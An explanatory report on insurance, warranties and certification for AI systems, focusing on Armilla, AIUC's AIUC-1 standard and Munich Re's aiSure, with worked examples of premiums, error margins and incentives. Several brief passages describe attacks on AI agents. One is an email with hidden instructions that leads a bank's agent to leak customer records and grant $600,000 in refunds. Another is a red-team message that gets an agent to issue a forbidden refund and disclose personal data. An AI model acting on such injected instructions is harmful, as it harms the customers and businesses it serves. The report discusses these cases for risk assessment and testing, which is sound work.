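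The prices in the sample also show how much Armilla still depended on testing. A 4% premium on a $400,000 subscription is $16,000. If Armilla kept 15% of that, the agent's share in the earlier example, it would earn $2,400 from the warranty and perhaps $15,000 from the assessment. Warranties would bring in more than the assessment only if at least seven customers bought them for the same model. Seven such warranties would concentrate the insurers' risk, because one mistake in the shared assessment could lead to $2.8 million in refunds, against $112,000 in premiums.

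The narrow price range also means that a buyer learns more about a model's quality from knowing that it passed than from the price of its warranty. On a $400,000 contract, premiums for the safest and riskiest qualifying models would differ by at most $8,000. Passing does seem to have commercial value. The co-founder of Accend, a vendor of risk-assessment software, said in a testimonial that a large financial company had required an independent audit, and that Armilla was willing to guarantee the results when other auditors were not. Armilla chose which testimonials to publish, so they are better evidence of why vendors buy the warranty than of how well it works.

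### A missed target on a $400,000 contract

Armilla's *AI Warranties Gain Ground* (2025) gives 92% accuracy on a defined dataset as an example of a guarantee. Suppose a freight company pays $400,000 a year for software that classifies customs forms, and the vendor promises it will get 92% of them right. Under the 2024 sample terms, the warranty costs between $12,000 and $20,000 and pays at most $400,000. Six months later, the freight company checks a batch and finds the software got only 88% right. The vendor fails to fix it, and the freight company files a claim.

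The result may depend on how many forms the company checked. Software that is right 92% of the time will score a little higher on some batches and a little lower on others. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of cases. With p at 0.92, the margin is about 1.7 percentage points for 1,000 forms and 3.8 points for 200. Software that is as accurate as promised could therefore score anywhere from 88.2% to 95.8% on 200 forms.

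A contract could deal with this uncertainty in several ways, and the same 88% score leads to different results.

| Rule in the contract | 200 forms, 176 right | 1,000 forms, 880 right |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the score is below 92% | Pays | Pays |
| Pay if the score is below 92% by more than the margin for software that is 92% accurate | Pays, because the cut-off is 88.2% | Pays, because the cut-off is 90.3% |
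| Pay if 92% lies outside the margin around the measured score | Does not pay, because 88% plus 4.5 points is 92.5% | Pays, because 88% plus 2 points is 90% |

Under the second rule, the freight company receives $400,000 if the software gets 176 of the 200 forms right, but nothing if it gets 177 right. Under the third rule, the company receives nothing even at 176, because the margin is wider at 88% accuracy than at 92%. Both methods are common, so the contract has to specify one. The first rule avoids this argument but is hard on the vendor, since software that is truly 92% accurate would fail more than 40% of the time. A careful vendor would therefore promise less than its software had scored, perhaps 90%.

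The original assessment also has a margin of error, so if Armilla used 200 forms there too, the software may have been less than 92% accurate from the start. The margin on the difference between two 200-form tests is about 5.9 points, so a fall from 92% to 88% could be due to chance. With 1,000 forms in each test, the margin is 2.6 points and the fall is almost certainly real. The sample sheet sets no minimum number of cases.

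If the shortfall is real, its cause matters next. The 2024 sample excludes several of the likely ones:

- The vendor changed the model in a way that altered its performance.
- The buyer used data that was missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla had tested.
- Someone attacked the model or deliberately fooled it.
- The fault lay in a step before or after the model that the vendor's contract did not cover, such as a bad scanner.

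The second exclusion could cause the most trouble. If the freight company had started shipping to Brazil, the vendor could argue that Brazilian forms were outside the data Armilla had tested. The freight company could reply that the forms were new but complete and accurate.

The clearest remaining case is one in which nothing changed and the software was never as good as the assessment indicated. Another clause in the sample also supports this reading, because Armilla warrants only "the effectiveness and accuracy" of its own verification service. Read strictly, the 2024 warranty was close to a guarantee of the test. That is the remedy required by the argument for combining testing with insurance, but it covers less than a promise that the software will work all year.

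The terms have since changed, or at least vary between contracts. Armilla's current warranty page includes the example of an assistant for a bank's financial advisers, with a warranty that supports its resistance to jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's rules). The 2024 sample would have excluded jailbreaking as an adversarial attack.

The warranty for a newer customer, MKIII, offers a different remedy. MKIII sells American credit unions a model that predicts loan defaults. In November 2025, Armilla (2025) said it had tested the model and issued a warranty that would pay for "verified losses" if accuracy fell below a threshold. That could be worth far more than a refund, since one bad loan can cost more than the software. The announcement omitted the threshold and the maximum payout. Defaults take months or years to appear, so a credit union may need a long time to prove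 that the predictions were wrong.

Armilla also said that the guarantee removed the need for lengthy pilot projects. But a pilot would test the model on the credit union's own borrowers, which a test arranged by the vendor may not do. A credit union that skips the pilot relies on the warranty to pay for problems that it could have found beforehand.

### When US law treats a warranty as insurance

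In the United States, a company needs a state licence to sell insurance, but a software vendor can usually guarantee its own product without one. The boundary varies between states. Selarnick and Hoffnagle (2025) explain in *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* that a guarantee may escape insurance regulation if it is incidental to another legitimate business. Courts in several states look at the contract's "principal object and purpose", so a contract can meet the technical definition of insurance without being regulated as insurance.

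A guarantee also looks more like insurance when the vendor has little control over the risk, such as a flood shutting down a data centre. A vendor has much more control over how accurate its software is. Selarnick and Hoffnagle, lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that there is no precedent specific to AI guarantees. They advise companies to keep payouts close to the product's price, exclude events outside their control and include the guarantee in that price instead of charging for it separately. They also suggest that companies avoid marketing the guarantee as a major new offering.

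Armilla's 2024 sample follows some of this advice. It limits the payout to a year's fee and excludes wars, natural disasters and cyberattacks. But the buyer pays a separate premium, and the promise comes from a firm that neither built the model nor runs it. The sample also calls the buyer the "Named Insured". The clause limiting Armilla's promise to its own verification service might have helped in a dispute with a regulator, because a testing firm controls its tests.

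The arrangement that Armilla now sells is easier to classify. The vendor makes the promise to its customer as part of selling software, and an insurance policy reimburses the vendor when it has to pay. Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026) calls this Warranty and SLA Insurance, after the service-level agreement that sets performance targets in a software contract. MKIII's warranty uses a "CLIP", an abbreviation that Armilla does not explain. In the warranty business it usually means a contractual liability insurance policy, which covers what a company owes under its own guarantees.

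This version also covers liabilities that a company took on only by promising them in a contract, which technology E&O insurance often excludes. A start-up that guarantees 92% accuracy might therefore have no cover under its E&O policy for missing the target, even if that policy doesn't mention AI.

### The liability policy of April 2025

Armilla described itself as a managing general agent by October 2024, when the warranty was still its main product. The same year, it became a Lloyd's coverholder, able to issue policies on behalf of underwriters there. Lloyd's now describes it as an agent dedicated solely to AI liability insurance, whereas the earlier profile described it as an auditing firm.

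Chaucer was involved in nearly every stage of this change. It backed the warranty and bought shares in Armilla. InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance* reports that it also sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder and leads the binder, the agreement that sets out which policies Armilla may issue. Chaucer would therefore bear losses from careless testing directly, and is well placed to notice it. But as a shareholder it also gains if Armilla grows quickly, so it may be tempted to tolerate weak early results.

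Armilla launched the liability policy for companies that build or use AI on 30 April 2025 (Armilla, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that American companies could buy it and that it covered claims from anywhere in the world. Unlike the warranty, it normally pays only if somebody outside the company claims that the AI's underperformance harmed them. Armilla's announcement described underperformance broadly, as a failure to work as intended or errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) that lead to damages.

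In January 2026 Armilla expanded the policy. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* now lists six kinds of loss. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Model error: another party's financial loss from wrong output | A tax assistant invents a deduction, and a client pays a penalty |
| Model output: defamation, breach of confidence or disclosure of trade secrets | A bank's agent tells one customer that another is a fraudster |
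| Agent mistakes: wrong decisions or failure to pass a problem to a person | An agent refunds fees to ineligible customers, and the bank sues the start-up that sold it |
| Privacy and data leaks without a break-in | A chatbot reads out another customer's balance |
| Damage to other people's property | A warehouse system sends a forklift into a client's goods |
| Regulatory violations: defence costs and fines | A regulator investigates a hiring tool under Colorado's AI law |

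The January announcement, Armilla (2026), limits the last item to "insurable fines", because some places do not allow insurance to pay a company's fines. It also describes the cover as "all risks", which normally means a policy covers every cause of loss it does not exclude, so the value of the cover depends on the exclusions.

Armilla does not publish those exclusions. AgentInsured EU's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* gives the most specific public account. It says that Armilla declines medical diagnostics and mental-health applications, and that the policy excludes systems without the required activity logs and defects that the customer knew about but did not disclose. These terms would be unsurprising, but AgentInsured EU is a commercial site promoting its own route to AI insurance, and it cites a policy form without reproducing it. Armilla's January announcement listed healthcare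 as a priority sector but its current home page does not, so a hospital should ask to see the policy wording.

The same applies to the six losses. A notice on Armilla's website states that its descriptions of coverage "do not amend, modify, or supplement" any actual policy. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, including Armilla's policy. They counted a threat such as hallucination as covered if an insurer's product page named it, because they could check public pages but generally could not obtain the policies. They warn that their figures are an upper bound and that a stricter method would find substantially less cover.

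Armilla's home page gives the example of a purchasing agent that falls below its "Model Metric" for order accuracy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers. The clients claim their extra costs, and the policy covers the claims. If the policy requires the agent to miss its metric before it covers a mistake, the arguments about sample size apply again, and one very costly error by an otherwise accurate agent would not be covered. Armilla's other examples, a retail chatbot and a lending model, do not mention a metric, so it may apply only to some systems or some kinds of loss.

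American buyers also get less help from regulators than they do with ordinary insurance. Armilla sells through surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual risks and are generally not licensed or supervised by state insurance departments. These insurers have more freedom to write new kinds of policy, which makes it more important for customers to read the terms.

### What testing contributes to the price

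Armilla says its tests can replace the past claims data that insurers usually use to set prices. In *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure without years of claims* (Thaler, 2025), Ramakrishnan says the company can "project out the probability of that model failing". He adds that its data from hundreds of systems helps it estimate the resulting losses.

The second estimate is much harder. Suppose a test finds that a customer-service agent makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of conversations. Over 100,000 conversations a year, that is 500 mistakes. If one mistake in 100 leads to a $20,000 claim, the insurer should expect to pay $100,000 a year. If one in 1,000 does, the expected cost is $10,000. The test result is the same in both cases, and only claims data can show which figure is closer. Armilla tries to narrow the range with records of AI lawsuits, incidents and regulatory action.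 These can show what people sue over, but seldom how many similar mistakes led to no lawsuit.

The depth of the testing is also uncertain. Armilla's home page refers to a technical review of each system, and according to the January 2026 announcement, every policy came with independent certification. *Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026), by Armilla's head of distribution, Phil Dawson, describes underwriting somewhat differently, as a review of customers' own controls and assessments. The older product page promised cover within two weeks, but by June 2026 the company was telling start-ups that it could put cover in place in 24 hours.

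A day is enough to run useful automated tests if the customer provides access and agrees on what to measure, but hardly enough to interview the people who built and run the system or to watch how it behaves with real customers. Armilla may do more for larger policies, or follow up after the cover starts, but it does not publish a minimum standard. Its page for brokers, *AI Coverage to Help Your Clients Adopt AI*, promotes quick quotes, AI-assisted underwriting and competitive commissions. These are sensible ways to win business from brokers, but the same pressures led cyber insurers to ask fewer questions.

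Armilla normally earns a commission on each liability policy, even if the assessment behind it is brief. It could once charge for a long assessment, but on a small policy a long assessment is now largely a cost. The company still sells assessments and certificates separately, and has not disclosed how much of its revenue comes from them and how much from insurance.

### Higher limits and the arrangement with Chaucer

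In January 2026, Armilla announced that it had raised its coverage limit to $25 million per organisation. Its home page also gives a limit of $5 million per model. A company with one model could therefore buy only $5 million of cover, and would need at least five models to use the full $25 million. It is unclear from public descriptions whether five products built on the same underlying model would count as one model or five.

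The lower limit may be too small for the customers Armilla is trying to attract. Dawson writes that large companies now require their AI vendors to carry insurance, often for more than $10 million per claim. A vendor with one model would have to find at least half of that cover elsewhere. Armilla's examples suggest that many customers come because their own buyers require insurance. One was a voice-agent start-up that could not complete a sale to a call centre without AI insurance. Another, which sells image and video models, needed copyright cover for its first seven-figure contract.

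Such customers have reason to care more about the certificate of insurance than the details of the cover. The vendor needs the certificate to close the sale, and the buyer's purchasing team may only check that it exists. If neither reads the exclusions, insurers have little incentive to improve them.

A more practical problem is deciding which policy should pay when several might cover the same loss. In February 2026, Chaucer and Armilla introduced Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O insurance with Armilla's liability policy. Chaucer's part covers break-ins, ransomware, system outages and liability for technology services. Armilla's covers harm from a model's own behaviour when there has been no cyber event. The AI limit is $25 million or more, and the cyber limit is $10 million. A claim on one does not reduce the other.

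Some incidents fall under both cyber and AI policies. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email that lead a bank's AI agent to send out customer records and grant $600,000 in refunds. Leung and colleagues note that insurers could dispute whether such an attack counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, the usual test in a cyber policy. Vanguard AI has rules for dividing mixed claims by type of harm, so the cyber policy might cover the leaked records and the AI policy the refunds. Chaucer has not published the rules, so a customer would need to check how they would apply to several likely incidents before buying.

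The arrangement helps Chaucer as well. Its head of cyber insurance, Piers Tuggey, said the company wanted to keep AI losses from distorting policies that it had not designed or priced for them. Customers should have fewer disputes about which policy covers a loss, because the same insurer is involved in both. However, a single incident could cause Chaucer a loss on each policy.

Two more insurers, AXIS Capital and Convex, now back Armilla's liability policies alongside Chaucer. Outsiders still have little evidence of how the business is doing, because Armilla's website, its announcements and the press coverage of them give no premiums for the liability policy, no number of policies sold for either product, and no total for claims paid. The only public prices are those in the 2024 warranty sample. Armilla's marketing instead cites an October 2024 forecast by IDC, a market-research company,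 that 90% of AI vendors will use insurance-backed performance guarantees by 2028.

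## AIUC: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy

Armilla took about five years to move from testing to liability insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a Californian start-up, planned from the beginning to sell both and to have its own standard for AI agents. It publishes the standard, AIUC-1, tests agents against it, certifies companies that pass, and arranges insurance for those that want it.

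Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded AIUC in 2024, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. Kvist had been an early employee of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Dattani had been an insurance partner at the consultancy McKinsey and then chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. The newsletter Why You Should Join describes their plan in detail, though favourably, because it recommends start-ups to job-seekers. In its example, a start-up cannot get its customer-service agent past a trial because the buyer's security team wants to see attack tests and its lawyers want to know who pays for mistakes. AIUC offers a certificate for the security team and an insurance policy for the lawyers.

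### What AIUC-1 requires

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, asked for comments on how banks should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* came with a copy of the 15 July 2026 release of the standard, which has 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
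| Security | 10 | Have the agent attacked regularly to see whether it can be manipulated |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers and answers outside the agent's job |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Name someone to approve each kind of change, and plan for failures |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or in making weapons of mass destruction |

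Some requirements are mandatory and others optional. Under each one, AIUC lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. For instance, to limit an agent's access to data, a company should restrict the agent to the data its task needs, and may also give each agent its own verifiable identity.

Several safeguards that AIUC treats as optional matter a good deal for a bank whose agent grants refunds. They include a system that flags risky outputs for a person to review, and a way for people to intervene while the agent is working. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a start-up can apparently earn the certificate for an agent that issues refunds without asking anyone. A document that tells the buyer which safeguards the start-up provides and which the buyer has to set up is also optional. Without it, the start-up and the buyer might each assume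 that the other was monitoring the daily total of refunds.

Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. They cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's job, customer-defined risks, hallucinations, and the agent's use of tools such as a payment system. These requirements are much more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI. But the requirement on hallucinations, for example, sets a minimum testing frequency and no maximum hallucination rate. The pass mark depends on the criteria the testers adopt for each assessment, so two certified agents could differ widely in how often they hallucinate.

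Companies can meet some other requirements largely with documents. For example, a company must "implement or document" safeguards against catastrophic misuse, which may allow a start-up that rents its model to point to the model developer's protections. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for many years, thinks documents alone can be enough in the safety and society areas. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he advises buyers to look closely at the tests behind those areas.

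AIUC revises the standard every quarter. An update in early 2026 merged two requirements into others. The July release includes two that apply mainly to coding agents, which write software and often hold the passwords to other systems:

- Companies must keep passwords and other secrets from leaking. They should scan what users paste in, stop the agent from writing passwords into its code, and store the ones it needs in a separate, encrypted system.
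- Companies must steer the agent towards secure ways of writing code and prevent known vulnerabilities in what it produces.

A coding agent can cause damage long after it finishes a task, because a flaw in the code it wrote may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. An older standard for software companies might not cover this risk, since a company's own systems could be secure while its agent wrote insecure code for customers. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so it can respond quickly to such problems. But certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version applied.

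### A customer-service agent, from scoping to insurance

The first step is to agree on what to certify. Why You Should Join gives the example of an agent that can open and change support tickets, issue refunds through a payment system and search earlier conversations. The start-up and AIUC list these tools, the data behind them and the decisions the agent must pass to a person, and this list determines the tests.

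This step matters because the start-up has considerable freedom in drawing the boundary. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agents to submit. A start-up could in principle have a version certified that only answers questions and sell the bank another that also moves money. Schellman, an American audit firm that assesses companies under AIUC-1, says customers with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

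Testers then attack the agent. In the newsletter's example, they find three faults: a carefully worded message gets the agent to grant a full refund that the rules forbid, the agent accepts unlimited automated queries, and one of its answers reveals personal data from an earlier conversation. The start-up adds a check of the refund rules before each payment, requires a person to approve large refunds, limits the number of queries and removes personal data from the records the agent searches. AIUC repeats the failed tests until the agent passes.

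Passing a repeated test is weaker evidence than passing a new one, because the start-up knows what the testers will try. It may have blocked one wording of an attack but not others.

The repairs in this example would also have done little for the bank that lost $600,000 through $40 refunds, because a rule about large refunds would have caught none of them. A limit on the number of refunds would have worked better. If the agent could grant at most 100 a day without approval, it could give away at most $120,000 in a 30-day month at $40 each. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as the hypothetical case in its filing and lists limits on the rate or value of transactions among the evidence a company would show, but such a limit protects the bank only if it is set low enough.

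While the tests are under way, an auditor examines how the start-up runs the agent. The auditor checks who approves changes, whether the start-up keeps records of what the agent does, and whether it has plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations that cost customers money. Each plan needs a named person in charge. The auditor also samples records to see whether staff follow the procedures.

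Schellman says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer-service agent, gives a range of roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent is tested at least every three months.

The start-up can then buy insurance. Its test results and history of changes help set the price, the limit and the retention, and a company with serious unresolved faults has to fix them first. Why You Should Join ends its example with an insurance claim. A month after deployment, a change disrupts the refund tool, the agent grants several thousand dollars of unauthorised refunds, and the policy pays whatever exceeds the retention. With the $100,000 retention in the earlier example, the policy would pay nothing. Such insurance is useful for rare large losses, but much less so for the small mistakes that agents make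 more often.

The timing in that example is realistic, because a change made a month after one test could go unexamined for two more months. The start-up's own checks would have to catch it, so the insurer has reason to care about the auditor's work as well as the attack tests.

### Who audits, who tests and who certifies

When the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched with a $15m seed round in July 2025, Gallin (2025) described it as combining audits, standards and insurance. Fortune (2025) wrote that AIUC aimed to build the insurance, audit and certification infrastructure for AI agents. Later that year, Why You Should Join wrote that AIUC based its insurance prices on "the very audit it runs".

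A year after the launch, AIUC described a different division of work to the Financial Stability Board. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC now assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material. Outsiders now do part of the work that AIUC first presented as its own, though its early descriptions were brief, so it may have planned some of this from the start.

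Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI, the British standards body, also carries out the audit of controls, and Sensiba, an American accounting firm, describes itself as provisionally accredited in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. These firms bring experience and reputations from other kinds of audit. But the customer chooses among them, which creates the usual temptation to be lenient. They also depend on AIUC, which can withdraw their accreditation and benefits when more companies earn certificates.

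AIUC does all the technical testing for AIUC-1, so a start-up that wants the certificate cannot shop around for an easier tester, whereas the factories in Gujarat could choose an easier auditor. This removes one source of pressure to be lenient. But the start-up can still choose a different certificate or none, and AIUC needs customers for its standard to catch on.

AIUC also judges work it helped prepare. According to Schellman, the assessment begins with AIUC's team working with the customer to identify gaps and set up the technical environment. This helps a start-up that has never been audited, but it also makes it harder for AIUC to say at the end that the preparations were inadequate. Rules for financial auditors generally stop them from auditing their own work for this reason.

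Zeltser thinks the most serious weakness of AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. One such conflict is that AIUC wrote the requirements for outside tests every three months and is paid to do them. Frequent testing makes sense for software that changes often, but a standard-setter with no testing business would be more credible in deciding how often to test.

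Other certificates separate these jobs more. Outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how well a service company protects its customers' data. Only AIUC accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

That may be changing. In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint product. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's involvement could give buyers more confidence in the auditors, but it would not settle the conflict over the technical tests unless someone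 other than AIUC also began to run or check them.

In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to STAR, its public registry of security assessments. Buyers can now find AIUC-1 certificates alongside others they already use. But the alliance helped develop AIUC-1, so its decision to list the certificate is weaker evidence of quality than an outsider's would be.

In its filing, AIUC disclosed that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance and said its recommendations favoured no vendor. It asked the Board to encourage independent review of important AI systems, by a bank's own staff where they had the skills and otherwise by an outside assessor. It also conceded to critics that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", and that a vendor's certificate does not show that a particular bank has configured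 the system properly. The bank with the refund agent should therefore run its own tests after connecting the agent to its payment system, even if the start-up has a valid certificate.

### Customers, the ElevenLabs policy and the $50 million limit

AIUC's early customers included several large sellers of customer-service agents. One of them, Ada, used its certificate to help win approval for a deployment at a large social media company, according to Why You Should Join. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) found that start-up founders had mixed reactions at the launch. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate is that buyers are asking for it.

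In 2026, certification spread to companies that sell to accountants and finance departments. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) lists Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, in May and BlackLine, a financial software company, in November. KPMG has announced that it is the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified AI capability.

These announcements concern certificates. *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, stresses that the standard and the insurance are separate businesses and that buying the insurance is optional for certified companies. A bank that sees a company's AIUC-1 certificate therefore cannot assume that the company also has the insurance. Making the insurance optional also brings back some adverse selection, because if two start-ups have passed the same tests, the one that privately knows of a weakness has more reason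 to buy cover.

AI insurance was already on sale when ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, took out a policy through AIUC in February 2026, although some claimed that policy was the first. Armilla's liability policy had been on sale since April 2025, and Why You Should Join had already named Lloyd's underwriters among the companies that entered the market in 2025. A narrower claim would be easier to defend, such as that ElevenLabs was the first to insure agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate.

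AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. At its launch, the start-up said that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed the policies, but it did not name them. The $50 million is best read as the most AIUC hoped to arrange for one customer. It does not show that any customer has bought that much, or that the same amount is available for every kind of loss. It is twice the limit Armilla advertises for one organisation, but Armilla names its insurers, so a buyer can look up their finances.

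The largest advertised policy, $50 million, might not cover the losses AIUC has in mind. According to Neely's summary in *AIUC $40m* (2026), the company's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A start-up with that policy would have to find the other $150 million itself, and would probably go bankrupt before it could.

### What AIUC earns from one customer

Companies pay for certification and testing. If they also buy insurance, the insurer collects the premium and pays AIUC a commission. *Why You Should Join* states that the partner insurer, not AIUC, issues the policy. It describes the arrangement as similar to that of a managing general agent (MGA), with a possible extra commission if the policies as a whole meet targets for claims and sales.

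Suppose a start-up pays $50,000 a year for certification and testing, and a $100,000 premium. The fee is illustrative, but lies within the $20,000 to $60,000 that the newsletter gives for a SOC 2 audit. At a commission of 20%, AIUC's income would be:

| Source | AIUC receives | Share of its income |
|---|---|---|
| Certification and testing | $50,000 | 71% |
| Commission on the premium | $20,000 | 29% |
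| Total | $70,000 | 100% |

AIUC would earn the 71% even if the start-up had no insurance, and claims do not reduce it. A claim does not reduce that year's basic commission either, because it depends on the premium.

If the agent fails and the insurer has to pay $2 million, the $80,000 it received after commission reduces its loss on this customer to $1.92 million before its own expenses, while AIUC still has its $70,000.

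If an outside auditor received $30,000 of the $50,000 in fees, AIUC would be left with $20,000 from testing and $20,000 from insurance. Using outside auditors may therefore have made AIUC more dependent on insurance, which strengthens its case that it has a reason to test carefully. But AIUC has no insurance income to protect when a customer buys only the certificate.

### How much AIUC loses when it is wrong

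Kvist says his team has "skin in the game", and Why You Should Join presents this as the main advantage over firms that only audit. The newsletter argues that claims will be costly if the standard is too weak. Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders respond in the same way to the comparison with credit-rating agencies, arguing that losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC.

In the example, the insurer bears the direct loss. AIUC's reply can still be right if claims reduce AIUC's income indirectly, which could happen in several ways.

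One is the extra commission. Suppose AIUC has 50 customers like the start-up, and the insurer also pays it 20% of any profit on their policies. The insurer receives $4 million after basic commission. In an ordinary year, the insurer pays $2 million in claims and has $500,000 of expenses, leaving a profit of $1.5 million, of which AIUC gets $300,000. One more $2 million claim would turn that profit into a loss, and AIUC would get no extra commission.

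| | Ordinary year | One more $2 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's fees and basic commission | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| AIUC's profit commission | $300,000 | $0 |
| AIUC's total income | $3.8 million | $3.5 million |
| Insurer's result after paying AIUC | $1.2 million profit | $500,000 loss |

AIUC loses 8% of its income and bears 15% of the additional claim. The insurer would bear all of a further $2 million claim in the same year, unless the agreement carried losses forward into later years, as many such agreements do.

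The profit commission also does little to discourage AIUC from accepting a bad risk. Suppose an applicant is so careless that the insurer should expect to pay $300,000 a year in claims, three times the premium. Accepting the applicant reduces the insurer's expected profit by $220,000, and AIUC's share of that reduction is $44,000. But AIUC also receives $70,000 in fees and basic commission, for a net gain of $26,000. The applicant becomes unprofitable for AIUC only when expected claims exceed $430,000.

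Testing fees account for most of that gap. If AIUC earned only the basic and profit commissions, it would lose money on any applicant with expected claims above $180,000. A firm paid both to test and to place insurance can therefore have less reason than an ordinary MGA to turn away a bad customer. AIUC might collect part of the testing fee from an applicant that fails, which would reduce this incentive problem, but few companies would keep paying for quarterly tests without a certificate. The insurer can protect itself by setting strict rules on which customers AIUC may accept, or by approving the larger ones itself.

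A stronger threat is that an insurer that loses money can decline to renew the agreement. In this example, AIUC would then lose $1 million a year in basic commission. If one customer in five also gave up certification because it no longer led to insurance, AIUC would lose another $500,000 in fees, bringing the total loss to 43% of its income in the bad year. However, the insurer may need several years of claims to tell weak testing from bad luck. In the meantime, AIUC has a reason to grow quickly, and if one insurer leaves, another that wants to enter the market may replace it.

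Reputation may matter most. AIUC can sell certificates only while buyers trust them, and a major failure by a certified agent could drive away customers who never bought insurance. Preqin puts the company's value after its first round of funding at $57.4 million. If a scandal halved that, its owners would lose about $29 million, far more than the income from any single customer. The founders therefore have a serious reason to avoid disasters, but less reason to avoid modest leniency, because customers and insurers usually settle claims privately and buyers may never learn that a certified agent was involved.

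So AIUC has something to lose, but much less than "skin in the game" implies, and it would lose most of that only if other people noticed that its tests were poor. The phrase would fit better if AIUC paid a fixed share of every claim. At 10%, the $2 million claim would cost it $200,000, nearly three times what it earned from the customer.

AIUC may have the money to do this on a small scale. It raised $15 million at launch in a round led by the investor Nat Friedman, with the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among the other backers. In September 2026, Neely reported that the company had raised $40 million, citing a podcast interview with Kvist. That figure is unconfirmed and could be either a new round or the total to date.

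A 10% share of one loss at the advertised $50 million limit would cost AIUC $5 million, a third of what it raised in its first funding round. If a fault in one underlying model caused four such losses, AIUC would owe $20 million. Its investors presumably funded it to build the business, not to pay claims. AIUC would also need a licensed insurer or a similar arrangement to take on the risk. As a cheaper alternative, the insurer could hold back part of AIUC's commission for several years and keep it if claims were high. In the 50-customer example, holding back half the basic commission for three years would put $1.5 million of AIUC's income at risk.

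## Insurers that assess AI risk themselves

Armilla and AIUC assess AI systems, but insurers cover most of the losses. At Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, staff assess the system and set the price, and the company pays the claims itself. It launched its AI insurance product, aiSure, at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) calls aiSure the industry's first insurance for AI and says that few companies wanted it at first. Munich Re formed a dedicated team only in 2021.

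The first policy covered an anti-fraud model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes the three kinds of cover now available. One backs a vendor's performance guarantee, much as Armilla's warranty insurance does. Another pays for lawsuits, such as a claim that a model discriminated against applicants. The third, called Own Damages, pays a company for losses from AI it uses itself.

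Munich Re's Own Damages policy could cover the bank whose agent gave away $600,000 in refunds, a loss that liability insurance would not cover. The policy doesn't require anyone to be legally liable, so the bank could insure the agent directly and would not depend on the start-up's contract or finances. But it would pay only if the agent fell short of an agreed performance measure.

### From test results to a failure probability

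Munich Re first examines how the customer built the model and monitors it. In PLUS's *Demystifying AI Episode 2 Transcript* (2024), the underwriter Alexandra Matthews says the team checks whether the training data are representative. The team also asks whether the policyholder can measure outside factors that the AI does not control, or whether the policy should exclude them. It then reviews performance data. For this review, *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) lists stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data.

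The next step is to turn those data into a probability. Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, set out a method for models that predict a number. Most of them work at Munich Re, and one of their examples is a model that estimates the health of a battery. Suppose an error of more than two percentage points counts as a failure. The insurer takes batteries that the developer did not use in training, measures their true health, and counts how many of the model's estimates are too far off. In the simplest case, the estimated failure probability is

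(k + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of batteries and k the number of failures. With 30 failures among 1,000 batteries, the estimate is 31/1,001, or 3.1%. With no failures among 100, it is about 1% instead of zero, which is sensible because 100 good results cannot rule out a 1% failure rate.

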